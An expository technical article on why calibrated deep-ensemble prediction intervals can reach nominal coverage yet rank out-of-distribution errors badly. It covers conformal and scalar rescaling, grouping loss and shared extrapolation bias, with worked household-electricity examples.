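# Why calibrated deep-ensemble intervals can rank out-of-distribution inputs badly

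## Deep ensembles, prediction intervals and distribution shift

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task, each from a different random start. Their average prediction is usually more accurate than a single network's, and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Researchers use these ensembles to put error bars on predictions of house prices, molecular properties and fusion plasma stability. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but adds that their lead over other methods narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

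Error bars are useful when their width matches the typical size of the prediction errors, and also when they are wider for the predictions that are further off. A deep ensemble's error bars often have both properties on data that resemble the training data. On unfamiliar data, they may not be wider for the worse predictions, even if their width matched the typical error on familiar data.

### From five networks to one interval

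A household wants to predict its daily electricity use, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), from the outdoor temperature. It has two years of records, all from days between 0 and 25 °C.

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network, or member, has two outputs for an input $x$: a mean $\mu(x)$, which is its prediction, and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which is its estimate of the noise around that prediction. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one recorded value $y$ is

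$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

A larger predicted variance increases the first term of the loss and reduces the penalty for error in the second. For a group of similar days, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error on those days. Each member therefore learns the size of its own errors on the training data without labels for uncertainty.

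The members differ only in their random initial weights and the random order of their training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every member on the whole training set. Bagging, the older alternative, trains each member on a random resample that contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. It made performance worse in their experiments. They recommend five members as a default.

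To combine the members, they average the five bell curves and approximate the result by a single Gaussian. Its mean $\mu_*(x)$ is the average of the members' means. Its variance is

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\bigr)^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of members. The first term is the average noise that the members predict, and the second is the variance of their means. The square root of the second term alone is the *spread*, and the square root of the whole is the *total predicted uncertainty*.

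Suppose the five members predict 29, 30, 31, 32 and 33 kWh for a day at 5 °C, with noise variances of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The combined prediction is 31 kWh and the average noise variance is 7. The predictions differ from 31 by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so their squared distances average 2. The total variance is 7 + 2 = 9, and the total predicted uncertainty is its square root, 3 kWh. A Gaussian has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, so the 90% prediction interval is 31 ± 4.9, or 26.1 to 35.9 kWh.

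The spread here is only 1.4 kWh, and the noise term accounts for seven ninths of the variance. That is typical of familiar data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of a ten-member ensemble on Californian house prices, and noise accounts for 0.010 of the total 0.011.

### What the two terms stand for

The first term is usually called *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the data that more records of the same kind would not remove. The second term represents *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and which more data could in principle reduce.

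The split depends on the model as well as the world. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) points out that a die roll is random only to a model that does not track the die's motion. For the household, a weekend with guests is noise as long as temperature is the only input. Once somebody records the number of people at home, the network can learn to predict part of that variation.

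The ensemble's spread also doesn't capture every source of epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues list four: randomness in training, the limited sample of data, a model family that cannot represent the truth, and use of the model outside the domain where its training data are informative. Retraining from new random starts directly varies only the first. The particle-physics paper *Direct Bayesian Inference of Helicity Amplitudes from Detector-Level Scattering Data* (2026) treats its ensemble's spread as a measure of training randomness, finite data and approximation error, and accounts separately for physical effects missing from the simulation.

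### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside their prediction intervals. *Nominal* coverage is the intended share, 90% in the example above. One can measure coverage by computing an interval for each of a set of days not used in training and counting how many intervals contain the recorded use. If 90 of 100 do, coverage matches its nominal level. If it doesn't match, a common remedy is to multiply all the uncertainties by one number fitted on held-out data.

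Coverage is an average over inputs, so it can be close to nominal overall but too low for some groups of inputs. Vakhshouri (2026), in *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, tested neural networks that stand in for slow physics codes and predict how fast an instability grows at the edge of a fusion plasma. With one interval width for every plasma, coverage was 89.9% against a nominal 90%. Over-coverage of stable plasmas (94.7%) offset under-coverage of those with the fastest-growing instabilities (78.4%).

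### When the data change

Data are *in-distribution* if they come from the same source, under the same conditions, as the training data. For the household, this means another day like those in its records. *Out-of-distribution* data come from a different source or from changed conditions.

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change in frequency while the relation between input and target stays the same. A hard winter brings many more days near 0 °C, but a day at 2 °C uses as much electricity as it always did.
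- **Conditional shift.** The relation between the recorded inputs and the target changes. The household buys an electric car, and a day at 5 °C now takes 41 kWh instead of 31.
- **Extrapolation.** The model has to predict at inputs outside the region that the training data cover, such as a day at −15 °C.

Buying the car does not change the input to an ensemble that uses only temperature. The input is still 5 °C, so the five members make the same predictions as before, and 41 kWh lies well outside their interval. If the records had included a column for the car, the purchase would have appeared as a new input value.

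At −15 °C, covariate and conditional shift become hard to tell apart because the household has no old relation at that temperature to compare with a new one. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes the formal point that the usual definitions of a changed relation break down where the old and new input regions do not overlap.

The vocabulary also varies between papers. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls a change in the relation between inputs and target "concept shift", and gives the example of the line between local and world news, which depends on where the newspaper is. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) uses both that term and "conditional distribution shift". But in *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, "conditional shift" means that the inputs change within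 each class of the target while the classes keep their proportions. The definitions in the list above apply from here on.

"Out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. No step clearly marks where the photographs left the distribution. They also cite earlier work showing that, with inputs as complex as images, even ordinary test data almost never lie between the training examples, so models are always extrapolating to some extent. In practice, researchers label the test split in-distribution and label a second data set, which they choose or construct, out-of-distribution. Any measure of how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs depends on that choice.

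### Two meanings of "ranking out-of-distribution inputs"

Suppose the household now faces a month that mixes ordinary days with very cold ones. It could use the ensemble's uncertainty to pick out the cold days, which should have higher uncertainty than the ordinary ones. This is *novelty ranking*. It could also use the uncertainty to find which cold days the ensemble will predict worst, so that it can distrust those predictions. This is *error ranking*, and it requires uncertainties that increase with the size of the errors.

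Whether an input is novel depends only on the training data, but whether a model gets it wrong depends on the particular model. Guérin and colleagues note that a model can be right about an unfamiliar input, because it generalises, and wrong about a familiar one. They argue that a safety monitor exists to catch errors and that novelty is only a proxy for them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty should not be used to detect novelty, because high uncertainty is not the same as being out-of-distribution.

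Which of two models is better can depend on the task. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same image classifier once normally and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix version was better at telling handwritten digits from the kind of photographs it had trained on, but the normal version was better at ranking its own mistakes on familiar photographs.

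### Measuring the two rankings

The common measure of error ranking in regression is *Spearman's rank correlation* between uncertainty and absolute error. It replaces every value by its place in the order and correlates the places. For $N$ inputs without ties it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an input's place by uncertainty and its place by error. A value of 1 means that the two orders agree completely, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one reverses the other. Even excellent uncertainties do not reach 1. An input with high uncertainty can still have a small error by luck, as *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) notes.

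The usual measure of novelty ranking is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC can also measure how well uncertainty ranks errors, by comparing inputs whose true value fell outside the interval with the rest.

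*Selective prediction* turns error ranking into a decision. The model answers only the inputs with the lowest uncertainty and leaves the others to a person or a slower method. Plotting the average error against the share of inputs answered gives a curve that should rise as less certain inputs come in. (The selective-prediction literature calls this share "coverage" too. Here coverage always refers to intervals.)

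Researchers disagree about how to measure how well uncertainty ranks errors. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) advises against Spearman's correlation. It prefers the area between the selective-prediction curve and the ideal curve obtained by sorting inputs by their true errors, which was more robust in its tests. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) had already objected that a more accurate model can get a smaller area without ranking its errors any better. This objection seems right when comparing ensembles that differ in accuracy, and Spearman's correlation is the cleaner choice there. The curve is more useful for deciding how many inputs to defer instead of predicting.

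An invented example shows how much the two rankings can differ. Ensembles A and B make the same predictions on eight days, so their errors are identical, but they give different uncertainties. All values are in kWh.

| Day | Absolute error | Uncertainty, A | Uncertainty, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 1 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 8 °C | 3 | 4.6 | 3 |
| 5 °C | 5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 2 °C | 7 | 5.0 | 7 |
| −10 °C | 2 | 9 | 2 |
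| −12 °C | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| −14 °C | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| −16 °C | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Ensemble A gives each of the four cold days a higher uncertainty than every ordinary day, so its AUROC for novelty ranking is 1. Among the cold days, though, its uncertainty falls as the error rises, with a Spearman correlation of −1. Ensemble B ranks the cold days correctly by error, with a correlation of 1, but barely separates them from ordinary days. The cold day has the higher uncertainty in 10 of the 16 pairs of one cold and one ordinary day, an AUROC of 0.63.

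If the household accepts only the two cold-day predictions with the lowest uncertainty, its average error is 3 kWh with B and 7 kWh with A. Accepting all four would give an average error of 5 kWh, so selecting by A's uncertainty is worse than not selecting at all. Coverage is the same for both ensembles, since intervals extending 1.645 times the uncertainty on either side of the prediction contain the true value on all eight days.

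Real ensembles show the same pattern in a less extreme form. Vakhshouri trained a five-member ensemble on plasmas with one range of cross-sectional shapes and tested it on another. The ensemble's spread detected the new shapes with an AUROC of only 0.63, but in an unplanned analysis it detected predictions that missed their intervals with an AUROC of 0.86. Vakhshouri also found the opposite pattern in the same project. On familiar inputs, the correlation between spread and error was about zero once every member had finished training, and Vakhshouri kept the spread only to flag unfamiliar inputs. In a test on six real plasmas, it flagged all three from fusion devices absent from training and none of the three that the training had included. Vakhshouri notes that six cases are too few to estimate a rate.

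Why can a deep ensemble's prediction intervals have their nominal coverage on in-distribution data but fail to show which out-of-distribution inputs it will get wrong? Which changes to the ensemble's training or inputs would make its uncertainties correctly ranked as well as correctly sized?

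## What rescaling the intervals can and cannot change

*Scalar calibration*, the common remedy for wrong coverage, multiplies every predicted uncertainty by one positive number. The number comes from a *calibration set* of labelled data kept out of training. This can bring coverage to its nominal level on data like the calibration set, but it doesn't change which of two inputs has the higher uncertainty, so error ranking and novelty ranking stay the same.

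### Fitting the factor by likelihood

Let $e_i$ be the absolute error of the ensemble's prediction on calibration input $i$, and $u_i$ its predicted uncertainty there. The uncertainty can be the total predicted uncertainty or the spread alone. The likelihood version of scalar calibration reuses the Gaussian loss from training. It replaces each variance $u_i^2$ with $c^2u_i^2$ and looks for the factor $c$ that minimises the average loss over the $n$ calibration inputs:

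$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\log (c^2u_i^2)}{2}+\frac{e_i^2}{2c^2u_i^2}\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c^2$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{2c^2}-\frac{1}{2c^4}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{u_i^2}=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{u_i^2}.$$

The squared factor is the mean of squared error over predicted variance. If every error were twice its predicted uncertainty, $c$ would be 2.

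Suppose the household from the earlier example keeps 19 days out of training. It divides each day's error by that day's total predicted uncertainty and sorts the ratios: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 3.5. Their squares average 2.26, so $c$ is 1.50. For a day with a predicted uncertainty of 3 kWh, rescaling widens the 90% interval from ±4.9 kWh to ±7.4 kWh, which is 1.645 × 1.50 × 3.

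In this version, the multiplier 1.645 is right only if the errors are Gaussian, and the fit doesn't check the coverage itself. The factor $c$ is also sensitive to single bad days. If the largest ratio were 10 instead of 3.5, $c$ would rise to 2.6 and every interval would become about 75% wider.

### Fitting the factor by split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* skips the Gaussian assumption and reads the factor directly from the sorted ratios. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it for any number that is meant to grow with uncertainty, including the variance across an ensemble. With $\alpha$ as the accepted share of misses, such as 0.1, the steps are:

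1. Train the ensemble on one part of the data and keep the rest as the calibration set.
2. For each of the $n$ calibration inputs, compute the ratio $r_i = e_i/u_i$.
3. Sort the ratios and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new input $x$, report the interval $\mu_*(x)\pm \hat q\,u(x)$.

For the household, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The eighteenth smallest ratio is 2.4, so a day with an uncertainty of 3 kWh gets an interval of ±7.2 kWh. That is close to the ±7.4 kWh from the likelihood version, but here the interval would stay the same if the largest ratio were 10. Each nominal level needs its own factor. For 80% intervals, it is the sixteenth smallest ratio, which is 2.0. With fewer than nine calibration days, $k$ exceeds $n$ at the 90% level, and the only valid interval is infinitely wide.

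Matlia, Moya and Lin (2026), in *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles*, apply this recipe to the spread of an ensemble that predicts how physical systems evolve, such as a power grid after a disturbance. They add a small constant to the spread before dividing the error by it, because otherwise any error on an input where all members agreed exactly would give an infinite ratio.

### Why the conformal factor gives nominal coverage

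The coverage guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that a sequence of random data points is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite collection, even though those depend on each other. The household's 19 calibration days and one test day are exchangeable if it picks all 20 at random from the same two years, but not if it calibrates on summer days and then predicts winter ones.

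Adding the test day's ratio to the 19 calibration ratios gives 20 ratios. The ensemble was not trained on any of these 20 days, and the same formula produces every ratio, so the ratios are exchangeable, as the days are. If no two ratios are equal, the test ratio is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the list sorted from smallest to largest. The true value lies inside the interval exactly when the test ratio is no larger than the eighteenth smallest calibration ratio, which means it takes one of the first 18 places. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. In general it is $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by at most $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise this probability.

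The same argument shows why the factor has to come from data outside the training set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) points out that a model probably overfits its training data, so its errors there tend to be smaller than on a new input. If the factor came from the training data, the test ratio would tend to be among the largest in the list, and coverage would fall below the target.

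The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as test days. Once the household has its particular 19 days, its long-run coverage is a fixed number near 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of that number for independent data without ties. When $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is a whole number, its mean is 90% and its variance is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. The standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points with 19 days and 1 point with about 1,000.

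Dependence between data points can weaken the guarantee further. Matlia and colleagues calibrate on curves with many points each, and neighbouring points have similar errors, so they assume only that whole curves are exchangeable. With nine calibration curves, their lower bound on coverage is about 81% for a nominal 90%, however many points each curve has. The bound approaches 90% only as the number of curves grows.

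The first step of the argument fails under distribution shift. After the household buys an electric car, errors of 10 kWh become common, and a new day's ratio is no longer equally likely to take any place in the list. The ordinary factor therefore has no guarantee. Weighted conformal prediction, covered in the section on recalibration, restores the guarantee for some shifts.

### Coverage does not require informative uncertainties

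The argument requires only that the same rule for $u(x)$ apply to every input, so $u(x)$ need not measure uncertainty. Setting $u(x)=1$ everywhere gives intervals of constant width that reach nominal coverage. Drawing $u(x)$ at random also gives nominal coverage if the draws are independent and come from the same distribution for calibration and test inputs, which keeps the ratios exchangeable. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) gives a proof for conformal scores that include independent random noise.

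Suppose half of the days are easy, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1 kWh, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 3 kWh. The household has a very large calibration set and tries four kinds of uncertainty estimates. Correct estimates are 1 on easy days and 3 on hard days. Constant estimates are always 1. Random estimates are 1 or 3 with equal probability each day, and reversed estimates are 3 on easy days and 1 on hard days.

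| Uncertainty | Half-width, easy days (kWh) | Half-width, hard days (kWh) | Coverage, easy days | Coverage, hard days | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.6 | 4.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Constant | 3.8 | 3.8 | >99% | 80% | 90% |
| Random | 2.6 or 7.9 | 2.6 or 7.9 | >99% | 80% | 90% |
| Reversed | 11.5 | 3.8 | >99% | 80% | 90% |

All four have 90% coverage overall. Because the reversed uncertainties are badly ordered, their intervals have to be wider to reach that coverage, with an average half-width of 7.7 kWh compared with 3.3 kWh for the correct ones. A user who checks only coverage would not notice the difference.

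The overall coverage in the last column is *marginal coverage*. *Conditional coverage* is the stronger property that the interval contains the true value with 90% probability at each input. Only the correct uncertainties in the table have it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, as temperature does, any method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible data source must return an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time. A finite set of records cannot rule out a sudden jump in electricity use at an exact temperature it doesn't contain, so any finite interval there could be wrong. Using a separate conformal factor for each group can achieve coverage within a few broad groups, but a group without calibration data gets an infinite factor. If the household defined a group for days below −10 °C, it could not use its two years of milder records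 to determine how wide those intervals should be.

Classification has an even simpler example. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) notes that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if it ignores its input and always predicts how common each class is. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) compares 21 classifiers, including this one, on 30 two-class tasks. That classifier has the best average rank for calibration and the worst for telling the classes apart. The calibration measure somewhat favours it, because the measure mainly tests whether the average predicted probability matches the overall frequency. But the example would hold under a stricter measure too, because the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

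### Why a positive factor leaves the rankings unchanged

Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function, such as multiplication by a positive $c$. For any two inputs $i$ and $j$,

$$u_i<u_j \iff g(u_i)<g(u_j),$$

and equal uncertainties stay equal. Three results follow.

Rescaling the intervals does not change **Spearman's correlation** between uncertainty and error. Every input keeps its rank by uncertainty, and because the predictions stay the same, it also keeps its rank by error. The differences $d_i$ in the formula are therefore unchanged.

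AUROC depends only on which input in each pair has the higher uncertainty. Rescaling with $g$ does not change that order, so AUROC stays the same, whether it measures novelty ranking or the detection of large errors.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the uncertainty $u$ exceeds a threshold $t$, chosen so that 95% of calibration inputs do not exceed it. Choosing the threshold the same way after rescaling gives $g(t)$. An input then triggers the alarm if $g(u)>g(t)$, which is the same condition as $u>t$, so rescaling does not change which inputs trigger the alarm.

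This holds on familiar data and under any shift, with a calibration set of any size, and whether the factors come from the likelihood or the conformal version. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, state the same result for the confidence scores of language models and extend it to selective prediction. The order in which a system would defer inputs to a person stays the same, so the error curve does too.

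Rescaling still matters for decisions that depend on the absolute size of the uncertainty. If the household buys extra power in advance whenever its uncertainty exceeds 5 kWh, multiplying every uncertainty by 1.5 makes it buy on more days. The added days are the next most uncertain ones, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking.

### Five cold days

Suppose the household now uses the spread alone as its uncertainty. On ordinary days the spread is much smaller than the typical error, so the conformal factor is large, say 4. The next five days are colder than any in its records, and the members agree most closely on the days when their errors are largest. All values are in kWh.

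| Day | Absolute error | Spread | Half-width, factor 4 | Half-width, factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −11 °C | 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 50 |
| −12 °C | 4 | 2.0 | 8 | 40 |
| −13 °C | 5 | 1.5 | 6 | 30 |
| −14 °C | 8 | 1.0 | 4 | 20 |
| −15 °C | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |

With the factor of 4, the intervals contain the true value on the three milder days and miss it on the two coldest. If the household later learns the true values and refits the factor on these five days, it needs a factor of 20 to cover the error of 10 kWh at −15 °C. All five intervals then contain the true value, but the one at −11 °C extends 50 kWh either side of a prediction that was off by 2 kWh.

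Ranking the five days by spread gives the reverse of ranking them by error. The rank differences are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and their squares sum to 40, so Spearman's correlation is $1-6\cdot 40/(5\cdot 24)=-1$. Rescaling the intervals by a factor of 4 or 20 leaves it at −1. If the household accepts only the two predictions with the lowest uncertainty, their average error is 9 kWh, compared with 5.8 kWh for all five days.

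An alarm based on the spread fails in the same way. If its threshold, chosen on the calibration set, is 1.2 kWh, it goes off on the three days with the smallest errors but not on the two with the largest. Scaling the spreads by 4 also raises the threshold to 4.8 kWh, so the same three days exceed it.

A strictly *decreasing* function would rank these days perfectly. But if larger spreads go with larger errors on ordinary days, the household would have no reason to choose such a function based on its calibration set.

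### Corrections that can change the order

The proof applies to strictly increasing functions of a single uncertainty. Corrections that use more than that single number can reorder inputs.

A user can change the ranking by scaling the two terms of the total variance separately, multiplying the noise variance by $a^2$ and the squared spread by $b^2$, and fitting both factors on the calibration set. For example, if one day has a noise variance of 9 and a squared spread of 1, and another has 4 for both, their totals are 10 and 8, so the first day ranks higher. With $a^2=0.5$ and $b^2=4$, the totals become 8.5 and 18, so the second day ranks higher.

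Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, developed a version of this for classification. Each member of the ensemble produces a *logit*, or raw score, for every class, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If $f_m$ is member $m$'s vector of logits and $\bar f$ the average over members, JUCAL replaces $f_m$ with

$$\frac{1}{c_1}\Bigl(\bar f + c_2\,(f_m-\bar f)\Bigr).$$

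Raising $c_1$ makes every member less confident, which increases the estimated noise. Raising $c_2$ pushes the members further apart without changing their average logits. The method tries a grid of values for the two constants and keeps the pair with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the calibration data.

Heiss and colleagues use two constants because an ensemble can misestimate noise and disagreement in opposite directions. Too much regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its data closely, usually makes an ensemble overestimate noise and underestimate disagreement. A single constant then leaves either familiar inputs with too much uncertainty or unfamiliar ones with too little. On text classification tasks, JUCAL reduced negative log-likelihood by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20% compared with existing calibration methods. A five-member ensemble with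 JUCAL could beat an ensemble of up to 50 members with a single constant. Heiss and colleagues also cite work by Azizi and colleagues that uses two constants in regression.

Two constants cannot correct the ranking of the five cold days if the noise term is the same on all of them, because any positive weight on the spread leaves the totals in the same wrong order. The calibration set may also provide little information about the right weight for the spread. In the house-price ensemble from the previous section, the spread contributed only about a tenth of the variance on familiar data, so changing its weight would barely affect the fit there, but it could change the intervals a lot on unfamiliar inputs with more disagreement.

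Conformal factors can reorder inputs if they differ between groups. Suppose the factor is 2 on weekdays and 3 at weekends. A weekday's uncertainty of 3 kWh becomes 6 kWh, while a weekend day's 2.5 kWh becomes 7.5 kWh, so the weekend day now ranks as more uncertain. In classification, Wu and Gales replace the single *temperature*, a number that divides all the logits, with separate temperatures for different regions. They object that a single temperature makes all predictions more confident or all of them less confident, which can spoil predictions that were rightly confident.

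Even a single temperature can change how a classifier ranks inputs by uncertainty when there are more than two classes. Heiss and colleagues write that standard calibration cannot change this ranking, but that is not strictly true if the classifier's uncertainty depends on its highest probability. Suppose it gives one picture probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and almost 0, and another 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. A temperature of one half squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The highest probabilities become 0.69 and 0.75, so the classifier is now more confident about the second picture. The ranking cannot change this way with two classes, or with one uncertainty per input as in regression.

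*Isotonic regression* fits a function that never decreases but can stay flat, so it can give several inputs the same uncertainty. These ties erase part of the ranking, which usually loses a little information but helps where the ranking was wrong. If the household fitted such a function to the squared errors of the five cold days, the best fit would be constant, giving every day an uncertainty of 6.5 kWh. This would remove the misleading ranking but leave the days unranked.

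Manokhin measured how much a recalibration of this kind affects the ranking by applying Venn-Abers calibration, which builds on isotonic regression, to three popular kinds of decision-tree ensemble. The miscalibration statistic fell by 32%, 77% and 86%, while the AUROC for separating the classes fell by only 0.6% or 0.7%. These are averages over familiar test data, so they don't show the effect under shift. They are consistent with more general advice in *proxymate*, a toolkit from Meta for checking measurements that stand in for slower or more expensive ones. In it, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) recommend recalibration for probabilities of the wrong size, but a new measurement or a retrained model for poor ranking.

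A calibrator that receives other features as well as the uncertainty can give different interval widths to inputs with the same uncertainty. If one of those features is the variable that shifted, such as the temperature or the measuring device, the calibrator can widen intervals specifically under the new conditions, provided it has data to learn by how much.

### The loss that remains after the best remapping

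How much can the best possible function of the uncertainty achieve? Dey and colleagues answer this for confidence scores by splitting the squared loss into parts. The same algebra works in regression. Suppose the aim is to predict the squared error $e^2$ from the uncertainty $u$ with some function $\tau(u)$. Write $v(x)$ for the true average squared error at input $x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(e^2-\tau(u))^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(e^2\mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{luck}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(v(x)\mid u)\bigr]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tau(u)-\mathbb{E}[e^2\mid u])^2\bigr]}_{\text{mapping error}}.$$

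Luck is the variation in squared error at a single input. *Grouping loss* comes from inputs that have the same uncertainty but different true average errors. Only mapping error depends on $\tau$, so recalibration can reduce only that term.

Suppose the household's ensemble gives many days an uncertainty of 3 kWh. The average squared error is 1 on the half of those days when the family is alone and 17 on the half when there are guests. The overall average is 9, which is $3^2$, so these uncertainties need no correction. Yet the grouping loss among these days is 64, the variance of two equally common values 1 and 17. A function of $u$ has the same value on all these days, because $u$ is 3 on each of them. A record of the number of people at home would distinguish the days with guests from the others.

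Dey and colleagues give a similar example for language models. A model answers every question with a confidence of 0.9, and 80% of its answers are right. All the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 makes the model perfectly calibrated and reduces the squared loss from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss, because the type of question is enough to predict every mistake.

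Requiring that the function never decrease can add another term to the loss. Wherever the true average error falls as the uncertainty rises, the best the function can do is stay level, as with the constant 6.5 kWh for the five cold days. Dey and colleagues call the resulting extra loss the *pooling gap*. In their experiments, predictors with more inputs could estimate confidence better, but compressing their output back into a function of the original score could lose the gain. A lower squared loss also didn't always lead to better decisions about which answers to send for review.

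### The ceiling on error ranking

The luck term also limits how well any uncertainties can rank errors. Suppose the uncertainties are perfect: at each input the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of exactly $u$. The absolute error is then $u|Z|$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable independent of $u$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log e=\log u+\log|Z|.$$

The variance of $\log|Z|$ is $\pi^2/8$, or about 1.23. If $s$ is the standard deviation of $\log u$ across inputs, the variance of $\log e$ is $s^2+\pi^2/8$, and the covariance between $\log u$ and $\log e$ is $s^2$. Their correlation is therefore

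$$\frac{s^2}{s\sqrt{s^2+\pi^2/8}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\pi^2/8}}.$$

With $s=0.3$, an input one standard deviation above the average in $\log u$ has an uncertainty about 35% above the median, and the Pearson correlation between the logarithms is only 0.26. This correlation is 0.41 for $s=0.5$ and 0.67 for $s=1$. If $\log u$ is Gaussian, Spearman's correlation at $s=0.3$ is a little higher, about 0.30.

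A low correlation on familiar data is therefore weak evidence against an ensemble. If its uncertainties vary by only about a third, a Spearman correlation of 0.25 is close to the best possible. Comparing groups of inputs is more informative because random variation in the errors averages out within each group. If the uncertainties are right, inputs with twice the uncertainty should have twice the root-mean-square error. With perfect uncertainties, the expected correlation is never below zero, so a clearly negative correlation over many inputs means that the uncertainties are in the wrong order.

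## Why ensemble members agree on inputs they get wrong

The members of an ensemble can share an error, and the spread does not register it. Let $y(x)$ be the true value at input $x$ and write member $m$'s prediction as

$$\mu_m(x)=y(x)+b(x)+d_m(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the error common to all members and the deviations $d_m(x)$ average to zero. The ensemble's error is then $b(x)$. The spread depends only on the $d_m(x)$, because $b(x)$ cancels out. The spread can rank errors only if the members happen to differ more where their common error is larger. It doesn't measure novelty directly either, because, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, computing it involves no comparison with the training inputs.

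Ensemble members can share an error because they are all too small for the task. The particle-physics paper *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found the same bias in every member of an ensemble of small networks and in their average, even though the training objective pushed the members apart. Larger networks reduced the bias on the largest values by up to a factor of 100. They may not help away from the training data, where the shared error can come from how networks extrapolate.

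### Extrapolation in straight lines

Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which output $\max(0,\,wx+b)$. With one input, each unit contributes a straight line with a single bend, so the network's output is a series of connected straight segments. Training puts the bends where they reduce the error on the data. Beyond the last bend, the output continues in a straight line.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with networks that learn $x^2$ from values of $x$ between −3 and 3. The slope of $x^2$ at 3 is 6, so beyond that point a ReLU network roughly follows the line $6x-9$, with an error of about $(x-3)^2$. At $x=6$ it predicts about 27 instead of 36. Smooth activation functions don't solve the problem. Networks of GELU units, which are common in language models, also eventually grow linearly in both directions. A network of sigmoid units levelled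 off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes correct. A ReLU network that learns $|x|$ from data on both sides of zero extrapolates it almost perfectly, because $|x|$ consists of two straight lines. Rocha and colleagues say that for this to happen, the network must be able to represent the true function exactly and the training data must include all the function's bends. A network trained on only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth won't reproduce the other 47.

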